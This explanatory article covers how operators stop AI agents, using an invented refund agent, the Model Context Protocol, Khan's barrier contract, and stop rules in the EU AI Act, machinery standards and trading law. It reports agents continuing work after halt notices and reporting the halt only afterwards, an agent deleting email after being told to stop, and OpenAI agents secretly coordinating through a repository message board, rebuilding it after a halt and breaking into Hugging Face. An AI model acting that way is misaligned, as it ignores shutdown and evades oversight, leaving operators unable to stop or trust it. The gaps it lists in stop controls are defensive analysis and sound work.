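# Disabling plugins and pausing scheduled tasks to stop an AI agent

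## How an AI agent acts, and what an administrator can switch off

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task by acting on other systems, for instance by sending an email, changing a file or paying a refund. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and has administrative control over it. Operators stop agents for routine reasons, such as a wrong price list or a change of policy, as well as alarming ones. Two of the most readily available controls are disabling a plugin and pausing a schedule. A plugin is an installable package that adds tools, instructions or connections to an agent. A schedule is a stored rule that starts the agent at set times or after set events. Actions may still occur after an administrator uses these controls, depending on where the controls sit in the chain between the model and the outside world.

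Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, starts from the fact that a language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a second program, called the harness, which sends the model its instructions, reads the reply, carries out the actions specified in it, returns the results to the model, and repeats until the work is finished. Joshi built one desktop harness and tested ten others by hand, so many of the paper's detailed findings rely on a single product, but the division between model and harness does not depend on it.

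A tool is one action the model can request, such as issuing a refund. Some tools run inside the harness, while others run in a tool server, a separate program that carries out the calls. Many harnesses communicate with tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside systems.

### An invented refund agent

In this invented example, a retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. Four running copies of the agent, called workers, read customers' complaints and issue refunds through a payments plugin. Each worker issues 2 refunds a minute, so together they issue 8 a minute, or 480 an hour. Three workers run in the retailer's own data centre, and the fourth runs in a hosted cloud session on another firm's computers.

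A schedule also starts a nightly job at 02:00 that issues 600 refunds, as many as the four workers process in 75 minutes. The agent needs an access token, a temporary digital pass, to use the payment service. The retailer's tokens last 60 minutes.

### From trigger to effect

Every refund begins with a trigger, such as a customer's message or a set time, that starts a run (one execution of the agent, from its trigger to its end). In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, a user can save a prompt and a set of connections as a scheduled task. The task can start at a set time, on a request from another program, or after an event on the code-hosting site GitHub, such as somebody proposing a change. One task can have all three kinds of trigger. Each task has an on/off switch that pauses it, and on business plans an owner can turn scheduled tasks off for every member of the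 organisation at once.

Once a run has started, the harness sends the model the complaint, its standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model's reply might name the refund tool and give an order number and an amount, but no money has moved yet. Joshi treats the model as untrusted and describes its reply as "a request, not a decision". Ordinary software has to carry out the request before any money reaches the customer's bank account, and an administrator can change or halt that software without the model's cooperation.

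The harness then checks the request. It may consult a list of rules, run a small program that can block the call, or ask a person. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) strongly recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call. That is difficult for a job that runs at 02:00, when nobody is awake to answer. Joshi points out that a request for approval can then wait forever, and proposes that an unattended run immediately refuse anything that would need a person's approval. The retailer must therefore have written a rule in advance that lets the agent issue refunds without asking, and an administrator can withdraw that rule.

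If the check passes, the harness sends the call to a tool server. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the harness the "host". It opens a separate connection to each tool server and controls which connections exist. A tool server can be a process on the same machine or a remote service. If somebody else runs the server, an administrator can't stop it by closing a program in the data centre, and it may keep working on the last call it received after the connection is gone.

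The tool server now presents the access token to the payment service. The payments company Stripe offers a real version of this arrangement, in which a plugin sets up the connection to Stripe's own tool server. According to Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, an agent can act on behalf of a particular user, who grants permission through a login page, or hold an agent key, which suits software that needs lasting access of its own. An administrator at the customer's company can disable this access for the whole team or revoke individual users' sessions. Stripe also marks creating a refund as an action that needs human confirmation, so the invented agent has less human oversight than Stripe intends for agents using its server.

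The last step is the effect, a change outside the agent. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, places it at the commit point, the moment after which the tool can no longer undo the action by itself. For an email, this is the handover for delivery, and for a payment, it is the request that captures the money. Everything before the commit point is preparation, so an administrator who blocks the call during that time prevents the refund, while one who acts later can only repair the result.

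A person may be able to cancel a refund when software cannot. Stripe's *Cancel a refund* states that a program can cancel a refund only while the refund is waiting for the customer to do something, which happens with only some payment methods. For card refunds, Stripe's *Canceling a refund* describes a very short window in which an employee may be able to cancel by hand from Stripe's web dashboard. The tool has already passed its commit point by then, even if an employee can still recover the money.

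The harness receives the result, adds it to the conversation, and calls the model again to choose the next step. One run can repeat this loop many times; Joshi's harness stops a run at about 100 rounds. The table follows the same path through the refund agent and lists the activity that each possible intervention would not affect.

| Point on the path | What an administrator can do | What carries on |
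|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Pause the schedule or remove the trigger | All four workers, and a nightly job that has already begun |
| Model request | Shut down the harness on one worker | The other workers, and any call already with the tool server |
| Permission check | Add a rule that refuses refund calls | The run itself, with its other tools |
| Dispatch | Disable the payments plugin or disconnect its tool server | The run itself, and any worker that gets the plugin from somewhere else |
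| Access token | Revoke the token at the payment service | The run itself, and any worker with a different token |
| Commit point | Cancel the refund, if the service still allows it | Every other refund |

### What the two controls do to a run

Unloading a plugin removes one way the agent can act. Anthropic describes a Claude Code plugin as a directory of components that the program installs and loads as one unit. These can include written instructions, small programs that run at set moments, and tool servers that run alongside every session in which the plugin is enabled. When the retailer unloads its payments plugin from a worker, that worker's harness can no longer offer the model a refund tool. The model may still output a refund request because it used the tool a minute earlier, but the harness has nowhere to send the request.

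The worker keeps running after the plugin is disabled. It still reads complaints, drafts replies and can use its other tools, and if one of those tools can reach the payment service, the worker still has access to it. Parts of the plugin can keep running too. In Claude Code, a plugin may start background monitors, which are small programs that watch a log or a web page and report changes to the model. According to Anthropic's *Plugins reference*, disabling the plugin mid-session does not stop monitors that are already running; they stop when the session ends.

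The fourth worker runs in the cloud and may have to be stopped separately. A Claude Code cloud session downloads the plugins that the user has enabled for an online account, and does not load those in the user's local settings. If the retailer's agent works the same way, disabling the payments plugin on all three data-centre machines would cut the rate from 8 refunds a minute to 2. The settings screen in the data centre would correctly show the plugin as disabled, but the cloud worker would keep issuing 120 refunds an hour for as long as it had a valid token.

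Pausing a schedule only prevents new runs from starting. If the administrator pauses the nightly 02:00 job at 01:59, none of that night's 600 refunds goes out. Pausing it at 02:01 stops the next night's refunds but not the current night's, because the run has already begun and no longer needs the schedule. Similarly, in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, suspending a scheduled job prevents later runs but doesn't affect any that have started. The four daytime workers don't depend on the 02:00 schedule, so pausing it has no effect on their 8 refunds a minute.

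Disabling a plugin or pausing the schedule does not end a run in progress. The run is a live process that already has its instructions, its connections and perhaps a token in memory. Disabling the plugin changes what the run can request next, and pausing the schedule changes what will start later, but neither recalls a request already sent to the payment service. Even an explicit command to end the run may not be enough, since Khan tested six open-source agent frameworks and found that none reliably prevented effects from occurring after a pause, cancellation or timeout.

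The trade publication TechTarget uses a similar case, a support agent that issues refunds outside company policy, and suggests disabling the agent, revoking its access to tools, and forcing its current sessions to halt. The two controls do not cover the last step. Suppose the retailer's administrator disables the plugin in the data centre and pauses the schedule, both at 01:50. The nightly job will not start, and the three local workers can request no more refunds. But a refund that one of them sent at 01:49 may still go through, and the cloud worker is unaffected, even though both screens would confirm that the change had worked.

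### Stopping a deployment and shutting down a model

The operator holds all of these controls, which act on one deployment, meaning one installation of an agent with its own settings, tools and tokens. The retailer pays a developer for access to the language model inside its agent, and the developer serves the same model to many other customers. The developer can take the much larger step of shutting the model down for everyone. The phrase "AI kill switch" can refer to either kind of control. TechTarget uses it for the operator's kind, which sits outside both the harness and the model's reasoning and cuts off a particular agent's access.

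Joshi also excludes the model and the developer's service from the harness. So the retailer can stop its refund agent without the developer's help, and the agents of the developer's other customers keep running as before.

Withdrawing a model does not necessarily stop the deployments that use it, because some harnesses switch to a backup when their chosen model is unavailable. Joshi describes backup chains of up to about three models, possibly from different vendors. The refund agent could lose its model and soon be issuing refunds with another. A refund already with the payment service can finish without a model.

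Hosting can make this distinction less clear, since the same company may develop the model and run the worker on its servers. Anthropic, for instance, normally runs Claude Code's scheduled tasks on cloud infrastructure it manages. If the retailer's fourth worker ran there, the administrator would have to stop it using the controls on Anthropic's website. This would still be an operator's stop, because the model would keep answering everyone else. The administrator would have to stop the three workers in the data centre separately.

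## Deciding what counts as an effective stop

A refund may still go through after a program has closed or someone has flipped a switch, so a stop should be judged by what can still happen outside the agent. In July 2026, Khan set out a four-clause test of this kind, called the "barrier contract". An operator can check each clause against a record of which effects occurred and when.

### Khan's four clauses

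The clauses apply to gated effects, meaning those the operator has put behind a stop control. If the retailer now requires an employee to approve every refund, refunds are gated but order lookups are not. Khan applies the clauses at the commit point, so a worker can keep reading complaints and preparing payments without breaking any clause, as long as no money moves.

The approval clause forbids a run from producing any gated effect between a pause and the decision. Say a customer wants refunds for a coat and a pair of shoes, and the worker pauses to ask an employee about the coat. If the shoe refund goes out before the employee decides, the worker has broken the clause, even if the employee would have approved both. Both refunds must wait for the decision, however long it takes.

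The rejection clause requires that a rejected effect never happen. If the employee rejects the coat refund at 14:05, a program must not retry it at 14:06. A refund that went out at 14:04, before the employee had decided, also breaks the clause, because the customer would already have the money when the employee's screen showed a rejection.

The clause on resuming allows each effect to happen at most once. A worker might refund the coat and then pause to ask an employee whether it may also send a voucher. Some agent frameworks resume by rerunning the interrupted step from the beginning, which here would refund the coat a second time. The employee would have approved the voucher without being asked about a second refund.

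After a cancellation or timeout, no further effect of a run may occur once the caller sees that the run has stopped. The caller is the person or program that ordered the stop. If an administrator cancels a run at 01:50:00 and receives confirmation at 01:50:05, a refund at 01:50:03 is allowed, but a refund at 01:50:06 is a late effect because the administrator had already been told that the run was over.

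No framework developer has formally promised all this. Khan infers the contract from the names of the controls, the advice practitioners give one another, and the developers' documentation. The documentation for LangGraph, one of the frameworks Khan tested, describes pausing "graph execution", which suggests the whole workflow, not just one branch. Khan also found that a framework maintainer had filed an issue about the missing barrier, which suggests that at least some developers read the controls the same way.

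An operator who requires approval before a refund expects that refund to wait, and isn't thinking about how the software schedules its work. A developer could object that software is supposed to run several branches at once, and that one waiting branch shouldn't hold up the rest. Khan accepts this for branches in general but defends the operator's narrower expectation. That expectation seems right for the retailer, since the money is gone whichever branch sent it. But none of Khan's six frameworks fully met it, so the retailer should test its own agent before relying on the pause button.

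### Measuring a stop

The contract covers one run at a time and specifies only what must not happen, so the retailer could satisfy every clause and still lose a lot of money. The cancellation clause takes effect only when the confirmation arrives, so software that took an hour to confirm could let 480 refunds go out first without breaching it. Khan deliberately left out any guarantee that someone will decide on a held refund, so an agent that stays paused forever complies. The cloud worker could also keep working without breaching the contract if nobody had cancelled its run.

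Seven further properties fill these gaps. An operator can count or time the first three, and can check the others by inspection or rehearsal.

| Property | What to check | Example from the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of everything able to cause effects that the stop reached | Three of the four workers, or 75% |
| Delay | The time from the stop order to the last effect | Order at 01:50:00, last refund at 01:50:15 |
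| Late effects | The number of effects after the confirmation | Refunds made after the screen showed "stopped" |
| No restart without permission | Whether any run begins before a named person allows it | The 02:00 job stays off, and no program relaunches a worker |
| Independence from the agent's consent | Whether the stop holds if the model keeps requesting the action | Refund requests continue, but no money moves |
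| Safe resting state | What unfinished work the stop leaves behind | No order that the shop lists as refunded but never paid |
| Evidence | Whether records from outside the agent support the answers above | The payment service's own list of refunds, with times |

Delay and late effects measure different failures. Suppose one stop control waits until all four workers are inactive and confirms after five minutes. At 8 refunds a minute, up to 40 go out after the order, but none is late because they all precede the confirmation. Another control confirms immediately while the workers continue for one more minute, so 8 refunds go out, all of them late. The second control loses less money but misleads the administrator, who may tell the finance department that the incident is over and stop watching. An operator who records only the delay would choose the second control without noticing that it confirms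 too early.

A stop that misses a worker can allow far more refunds than a slow one. A stop that reached all four workers but took 15 seconds would allow about 2 refunds. One that halted three workers instantly but missed the cloud worker could allow 120, if that worker's 60-minute token was new and nothing renewed it. The administrator should therefore check which workers the stop reached before trying to make it faster.

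The evidence has to come from outside the agent. A worker that has lost its connection to the payment service may have no record of a refund that succeeded, and a model's statement that it has stopped doesn't prove that it has. The payment service's list of refunds shows whether money moved, and its timestamps let the administrator separate refunds made before the confirmation from those made after it.

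### Stops in AI law, machinery and trading

Other fields defined an effective stop long before AI agents existed, and European law now defines one for some AI systems. These standards differ mainly in how they treat work that has already begun.

The EU AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the Act's rules on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The company that supplies the system must make this possible, as far as is appropriate and proportionate to the risk.

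The clause doesn't mention work already under way, so any duty to deal with it has to come from the words "safe state", which the article doesn't define. If a refund is already with the payment service, a lawyer could argue that "safe" means letting it finish and recording the result, or that it means cancelling the refund if possible. A separate clause requires that the overseers be able to override or reverse the system's output. That fits a mistaken refund better, although the retailer can reverse a payment only if the payment service allows it. The article also doesn't set a time limit or require anyone to count what happened after someone pressed the button.

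The Act is clearer on whether a stop can depend on the agent's consent. Recital 73, an explanatory passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself", where appropriate. A button that only asks the model to stop would be hard to reconcile with this.

These oversight duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in an amendment dated 8 July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, its official database of law. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public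 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A refund agent is probably not high-risk, so the retailer may never have to meet this standard.

Machinery engineers have more precise terms for stopping, set out in IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. CENELEC's *EN 60204-1:2018+A1:2025* (2025) is the European version, with some agreed changes. The standard defines three categories of stop, which the motor manufacturer JVL quotes in a product manual. A category 0 stop immediately removes power from the actuators, the parts that move the machine. JVL calls this "uncontrolled", because nothing then brakes or steers the moving parts. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has halted, then removes it. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on, according to Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop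 categories according to EN60204-1?*.

The manual section *Protective stop and emergency stop* describes a category 1 stop on an industrial robot, in which the motors brake the arm and the controller cuts their power after about one second. This brings the work to a quick, controlled end, whereas a category 0 stop leaves the robot in whatever position it coasts to. Neither stop requires the robot to finish the part it was making.

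The sensor manufacturer wenglor's *Stop Category* accepts categories 0 and 1 when there is danger, but allows category 2 only for changing how the machine operates. An administrator who disables a plugin but leaves the worker running with a valid token has done something close to a category 2 stop. A stop closer to category 1 would refuse new refunds, give the worker a few seconds to record the results of those already sent, and then revoke its token.

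The comparison is limited because a robot arm can't drive itself without power and soon comes to rest, but closing a worker does not recall a refund request it has already sent. A refund agent therefore needs a rule for requests that have already been sent, and financial regulators have written one.

In algorithmic trading, software decides when and how to buy or sell, and may send orders to several exchanges. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* of 19 July 2016, usually known as RTS 6, requires firms that trade this way in the EU to have a "kill functionality". Under Article 12, a firm must be able to cancel immediately, in an emergency, any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue, including orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client was responsible for each order, since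 otherwise it couldn't cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

This is the only one of the three standards that explicitly requires a firm to recall work already sent to someone else, though it doesn't require the firm to undo completed trades. If a faulty algorithm has sent 500 orders and the exchange has executed 300, the kill function withdraws the other 200. The firm still has to deal with the 300 trades, and Article 14 requires it to have arrangements for managing outstanding orders and positions. The article also requires the firm to be able to shut the algorithm down without creating disorderly trading conditions, which is the financial version of a safe resting state.

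ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), the EU financial markets regulator's answer to a question from firms, allows different systems to have different switches and procedures, as long as a single decision by the firm can immediately withdraw all its orders or any subset. Firms therefore do not need a single button connected to every system. The retailer could meet an equivalent standard with one control for its data centre and another for the cloud, if one person's decision triggers both.

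RTS 6 also covers several of the measurable properties. Compliance staff must always have access to the kill function or be in contact with someone who does. After a set number of repeated automatic executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on, which is an example of no restart without permission. Firms must also test every year that these controls still work under heavy load, using twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. If the retailer's busiest rate is 8 refunds a minute, an equivalent test would try the stop at 16. Despite these written rules, national regulators' supervision of algorithmic trading diverged in areas including testing and pre-trade controls, so ESMA (2026) published a briefing for them.

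Of the three standards, the trading rule suits the refund agent best, because trading software and refund software both act by sending instructions to another organisation. But an order can wait at an exchange until it finds a match, whereas Stripe lets a program cancel a refund only in limited cases. The retailer would have to create a similar waiting period itself. If its workers held each refund in the retailer's own queue for one minute before sending it, an administrator could withdraw about 8 refunds at any moment, but every customer would wait a minute longer.

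### Why asking the agent to stop is not enough

Typing "stop" into an agent's conversation is an unreliable way to stop it, even if the model always obeys. The model reads new text only when the harness calls it again, so the message can't affect a refund already sent to the payment service. A message to one worker doesn't reach the other three. And if the model's next reply contains another refund request, the harness will carry it out, because nothing in the harness has changed.

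In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, a platform for AI agents, reportedly kept deleting a user's email after the user told it to stop. One case can't show how often this happens. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that measured this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

The task was a routine health check on a server. The agent had to log in remotely, report the disk use, memory, load and busiest programs, and then write a summary. Its only tool ran commands, which it chose itself. After the first or second command, the experimenter delivered a notice that the operator had halted the operation and that any AI agent was to issue no further commands, report what it had done and return control to the operator. Some work always remained at that point, so the agent had to either stop or finish the task.

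Munirathinam delivered the notice through two channels. In 20 trials, it appeared at the end of the command's output, where a server could put it without access to the agent's conversation. In another 20, it arrived as a message in the conversation. Twenty control trials had no notice, and the agent completed the task in all of them.

| Condition | Stopped | Mentioned the halt | Further commands, on average |
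|---|---|---|---|
| Notice in the command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | About 2.5 |
| Notice in the conversation | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | About 2.5 |
| No notice | Not applicable | Not applicable | Completed the task in all 20 |

The channel used to deliver the stop notice affected whether the agents mentioned it, but not whether they stopped. When the notice arrived in the conversation, they typically ran the remaining commands, wrote the summary and only then reported that someone had asked them to halt. An administrator reading that final message might think the agent had complied.

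Munirathinam acknowledges that some of these agents may have been finishing a short task rather than defying an order. The commands only read information, so finishing them did no harm. But if the four refund workers averaged 2.5 more calls each after the message, the retailer would pay out 10 more refunds. The notice also ruled out finishing the task as a reason to continue, so it was right to count these trials as failures to stop.

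OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-4o mini in July 2024, and both are well behind the models available in late 2026. The result also doesn't hold for every model. When Munirathinam repeated the test with the notice in the command output, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials, while GPT-4o mini again stopped in none. With only 20 trials per model, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 56% to 94% for Gemini and from 0% to 17% for GPT-4o mini. Even Gemini's stop rate is too low for a control that has to work on the first attempt.

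The timing of the request matters too. In a separate test, Munirathinam presented a notice that prohibited automated access. The notice appeared at login, before the agent had begun its task. GPT-4o withdrew in 15 of 20 trials and GPT-4o mini in all 20. But in a smaller test, GPT-4o proceeded in 4 of 5 trials when its instructions included a line stating that the owner had authorised the work. This suggests that a text notice is not a dependable stop, because other text can override it.

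More recent models show the same inconsistency in a different setting. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park placed stop messages in web pages to halt agents carrying out harmful tasks. The agents used models including GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.3. The messages worked only some of the time, and their success depended heavily on the model. Every message also halted harmless agents, so an operator using this method might stop legitimate work but not the agent that caused the alarm. Other researchers have found that some models actively interfere with attempts to shut them down.

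Munirathinam then tested a stop that didn't depend on the model following the notice. A small program in the harness scanned every tool result for the halt notice and, if it found one, ended the loop before the model could make another request. On a simulated task with six models, the program stopped all 120 runs that contained the notice and none of the 60 that didn't. Without the program, the same models stopped in 28 of 120 trials after receiving the notice. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of those, and the other five models, including the much newer Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in 8 of 100.

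The perfect score is expected because a harness that has ended its loop can't call the model again. It confirms that the program worked as designed with real models. A request to stop is still a useful first step, since a cooperative agent may leave a tidy account of what it has done, but the administrator should send it alongside a control in the harness. That control protects only the workers whose harness contains it. Because the tools were simulated, the test also could not show what happens to a refund that the payment service has already accepted.

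## Listing everything that can still act

A harness control can halt some workers, but the administrator also has to list everything else that could issue a refund. Without that list, nobody can tell what a stop covers. The list has to include more than programs. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses the word "carrier" for any object that can preserve, pass on or use an agent's authority. Its examples include running tasks, stored timers and half-finished operations at another company, and many of these outlive the agent's own process.

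For each thing that can still act, the administrator needs to know where to find it, who can stop it and whether it is still active. Different teams and companies often control them, and the only person who can delete a message from the warehouse's queue may be unavailable at 02:00.

### Work that is running

Of the things that can still act, runs are the easiest to find. The harness or hosting platform usually lists active runs, and the operator can end them there. Administrators miss runs listed elsewhere, such as one on a cloud worker or a copy of the agent that an employee once started on a laptop.

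An agent can also hand part of its task to a helper agent, which starts its own run. The first agent's log normally records the handover. If the helper runs on another company's service, only that company's records show whether it is still active, and the operator has to ask the company to end it. Under both MCP and A2A (Agent2Agent, a protocol for passing tasks between agents), cancelling such a task means asking the other side to try to stop it. Zhu and Wang describe several ways to lose track of a remote helper: the service may not support cancellation, the helper may have started other helpers that nobody listed, or its output may arrive after the cancellation.

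A child process is a program that the agent's program starts, such as a script that sends 200 emails. It appears in the operating system's list of processes, and the machine's administrator can end it. It is easy to miss because it may keep running after the agent's program is closed, under a name unrelated to the agent.

### Work that is waiting

A message queue service stores instructions until a program is ready to carry them out. The team that runs the service can delete messages or stop the program that reads them. An administrator who checks only the number of waiting messages can miss one that a program has taken but not finished.

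Retries are harder to see. When a call fails, the harness, the plugin or the queue may schedule another attempt, sometimes recording it only in a program's memory. The agent's log shows the original call as a failure, so a reader may reasonably assume it won't run again. Whoever runs the component that holds the pending retry has to clear it.

Timers and cron entries start work at a set time. Cron is a standard scheduling program on Unix-like computers, and it keeps a separate table of commands for each user account. An agent that can run commands on a machine may be able to add a cron entry, which won't appear on the agent product's schedule page, so the machine's administrator has to read the tables directly, including the one for the account the agent uses. Zhu and Wang list a "forgotten generator", something that keeps creating new work, as one reason an operator can't declare a queue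 or trigger closed.

A webhook is a setting that makes one service contact another whenever a particular event occurs. The warehouse's system might contact the refund agent each time somebody scans a returned parcel. The webhook is set up in the warehouse's system, so that system's administrator can remove it, and the retailer can refuse the incoming requests. Nothing runs between events, so a search of the retailer's machines then would find no sign of the webhook.

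### Permissions and promises held elsewhere

The service that issued an access token can usually show that it exists and revoke it. But an agent may have used the token to obtain others, or passed a copy to a helper. Zhu and Wang point out that revoking the first token doesn't necessarily affect tokens derived from it or services that stored an earlier approval and no longer check. An inventory that lists "the agent's token" as one item is therefore probably incomplete.

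A reservation sets something aside for a later step to use, as when a hotel holds a room. The company holding the reservation has a record of it and can cancel it. People overlook reservations because nothing seems to have happened yet. The step that confirms a reservation may not check the original token again.

The last type is an operation that a provider has already accepted, such as a refund that a payment service is processing. Only the provider has a reliable record of it, and often only the provider can cancel it, if anyone can. If a provider accepted an effect before it began refusing the agent's requests, Zhu and Wang treat that effect as a fact to record, because the later refusal cannot undo it.

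### Three reassuring signals and one parcel

Zhu and Wang present a hypothetical case in which an administrator makes three sensible checks and still gets the wrong answer. Suppose the retailer also lets its agent send replacement goods. A worker reserves a coat in the warehouse's stock system, then puts a message in a queue asking the warehouse to ship it. A separate shipping program reads that queue and uses its own access to the stock system.

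The administrator now cancels the task, receives a confirmation, revokes the worker's token, and sees that the worker's process is gone. A minute later, the shipping program reads the message, finds the reserved coat, and ships it.

| Signal | What it establishes | Why the coat still ships |
|---|---|---|
| The task service confirms the cancellation | The service accepted or attempted the cancellation | The message had already left the task |
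| The token no longer works | The issuer will refuse that token | The shipping program uses its own |
| The process has ended | One program on one machine has stopped | The queue and the stock system are elsewhere |

All three signals are accurate, but the administrator wrongly infers from them that nothing can still act. To prevent the shipment, somebody has to remove the message before the shipping program acts on it, or make the warehouse refuse the order. Somebody should also release the reservation, or the coat will sit in the warehouse unsold.

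How much a cancelled task leaves behind depends on how far it had got. An administrator can often discard a task that the agent has only proposed. Once a service has accepted the task, the administrator may also have to find stored messages, and once the task is running, it may have given tokens to helpers. A task that is nearly finished may take effect before the cancellation does.

The case is a logical argument, but Zhu and Wang also tested a simpler version of it. They started a worker process, let it schedule an effect, and then sent a cancellation. In both runs that used cancellation alone, the worker acknowledged the request and the effect then went through. The effect was a harmless record in a local file, and no outside service was involved, so the test shows that this sequence can happen but not how often it happens in commercial products.

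### Work that somebody else has also authorised

Shutting down everything the agent has touched can stop legitimate work. Suppose the retailer's wholesale department uses the same shipping program, with its own permission. Turning the program off would keep the coat in the warehouse, along with every wholesale order. The shutdown might also be incomplete, because a message could already have reached another company's system that nobody thought to include.

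Leaving the program alone has the opposite problem, since it will ship the coat. A less obvious risk is that somebody could relabel the coat as a wholesale order, which would keep the agent's withdrawn authority in effect under another department's name.

Zhu and Wang propose recording which permission each piece of work relies on. Work that relied on the stopped agent may continue only if another party's permission is still valid and sufficient on its own, and only after a new decision to use that permission. The decision must cover the remaining work and nothing else. If a shipment needs approval from both customer service and wholesale, withdrawing either approval stops it.

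For the retailer, this means the inventory should list each of the shipping program's jobs separately and note who authorised it. The program can continue shipping the wholesale orders but not the coat, because the wholesale department never approved that shipment.

This precision depends on records that show who placed each order. If the queue stores only "ship one coat to this address", the administrator can't tell whose order it is, and has to choose between delaying a wholesale customer's order and letting the agent's parcel ship.

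### Items in transit and effects that do not exist yet

An inventory can be wrong even when every system reports accurately. Suppose the data centre reports at 01:50:00 that it has nothing to send, and a worker sends a message one second later. The warehouse checks its queue just before the message arrives and reports that the queue is empty. The inventory therefore misses the message, although both reports were true when made.

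The administrator can reduce this risk by blocking new work before starting the count. Zhu and Wang also give every handover between systems a unique identifier, so a checker can match each message sent with a record of what happened to it. Comparing totals is less reliable, because one lost message and one duplicate would leave the total unchanged.

Many of the effects that matter may not yet be in any queue when an alert is raised. In *AIRLOCK*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) tested a smart-home assistant that answered questions and switched a desk lamp on and off. They put a faulty entry in the schedule that the assistant read at the start, and raised an alert 15 seconds after it began serving users. In the median run, the assistant had already sent 7 faulty lamp commands by then and, left alone, would send 13 more, the first 7.6 seconds after the alert. They also tested seven benchmark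 workflows, in which agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable effects when the alert came.

Deleting queued commands would therefore have prevented almost nothing in those workflows. In the smart home, the assistant was going to create the remaining lamp commands from a memory that already contained the bad entry. Similarly, a refund worker that has read a wrong price list will miscalculate refunds for complaints that customers haven't yet written. The inventory should include every worker that read the list, which requires a record of what each one read.

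A list of individual items drawn up last month would omit the message a worker sent this morning. It is therefore more practical to keep a standing list of the places where carriers can appear, such as machines, queues, schedulers and outside services, and to look for individual items when the stop begins.

### The halt that did not last at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during tests of their cybersecurity skills. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had begun exchanging messages through a shared software repository. OpenAI had halted the tests before the break-in, but the halt did not last.

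A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. According to OpenAI, responders traced the activity to one of the tests and to the improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised against stopping the run because they saw no need. Heavy use by the agents brought the repository down on 4 July. The next day OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI told METR that it paused a number of tests over the next few days and switched to a new, empty repository on 6 July, which erased the messages. OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July. The earliest restarted agents in METR's data began at about 21:00 UTC that day, and by 17:00 UTC on 8 July, about 20 hours later, some agents were exchanging messages through the repository again.

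This failure differed from the coat's because OpenAI restarted the tests deliberately, and there is no sign that an old message survived to trigger anything. But the new repository still gave agents somewhere to write that other agents could read. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the loss of the message board as a side effect of rebuilding the repository. Another internal team had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders of the response did not understand the board's significance and had removed the channel without listing it as something that had to stay closed.

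The model itself may also have been part of the cause. OpenAI's technical report notes that the agents that rebuilt the channel had trained while an earlier board existed. If they learned the habit then, erasing a repository could not have removed it. An operator who plans to restart an agent should therefore list the shared places it can write to, including empty ones.

OpenAI carried out a much larger shutdown after it discovered the break-in. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts and ended six groups of running programs, all of which the models had created. They also disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using that family of models. Although OpenAI had full control of its own models, its list was missing one more version, which had been handling little traffic. OpenAI found that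 version and shut it down six days later, on 29 July. This part of the account comes only from OpenAI, because METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July.

### Which products document a way to stop

Most operators buy an agent product and depend on whatever stop controls its developer provides. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents and reports a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others run autonomously but had no documented stop option: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment.

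The lack of a stop button matters more for products that start work without a person. Staufer and colleagues include IBM watsonx and n8n among the platforms whose agents can respond to events, such as a new email, with no human involved in the task. To stop such an agent, an operator may have to remove its triggers and revoke its tokens.

Finding active runs can be difficult too. For 12 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reached a limit. For many business agents, public documents didn't make clear whether an operator could monitor individual runs.

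These figures describe documentation, which may not match what the products do. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the snapshot dates from 31 December 2025 and the researchers ran no experiments. They asked every company for corrections, but only four sent substantive comments. A product without a documented stop may still have one, and some of the 30 have probably changed since the snapshot.

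A documented stop may also cover only the agent's current run. The entry for Claude Code, for example, reads "User can pause/stop the agent at any time." An operator who stops the agent would still have to check separately for cron entries, queued messages and requests already sent to another company.

### The refund agent's inventory

The invented retailer's list of what can still act might look like this at 01:50, ten minutes before the nightly job. The agent has been in use long enough to have left work in several places.

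| Carrier | Where to look | Who can close it | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three data-centre workers | Process list on each machine | Retailer's administrator | Issue 6 refunds a minute |
| Cloud worker | Hosting firm's session page | Holder of the retailer's login there | Issue 2 refunds a minute |
| Helper agent that the cloud worker started | Cloud worker's log | Holder of the same login | Issue 30 refunds for lost parcels |
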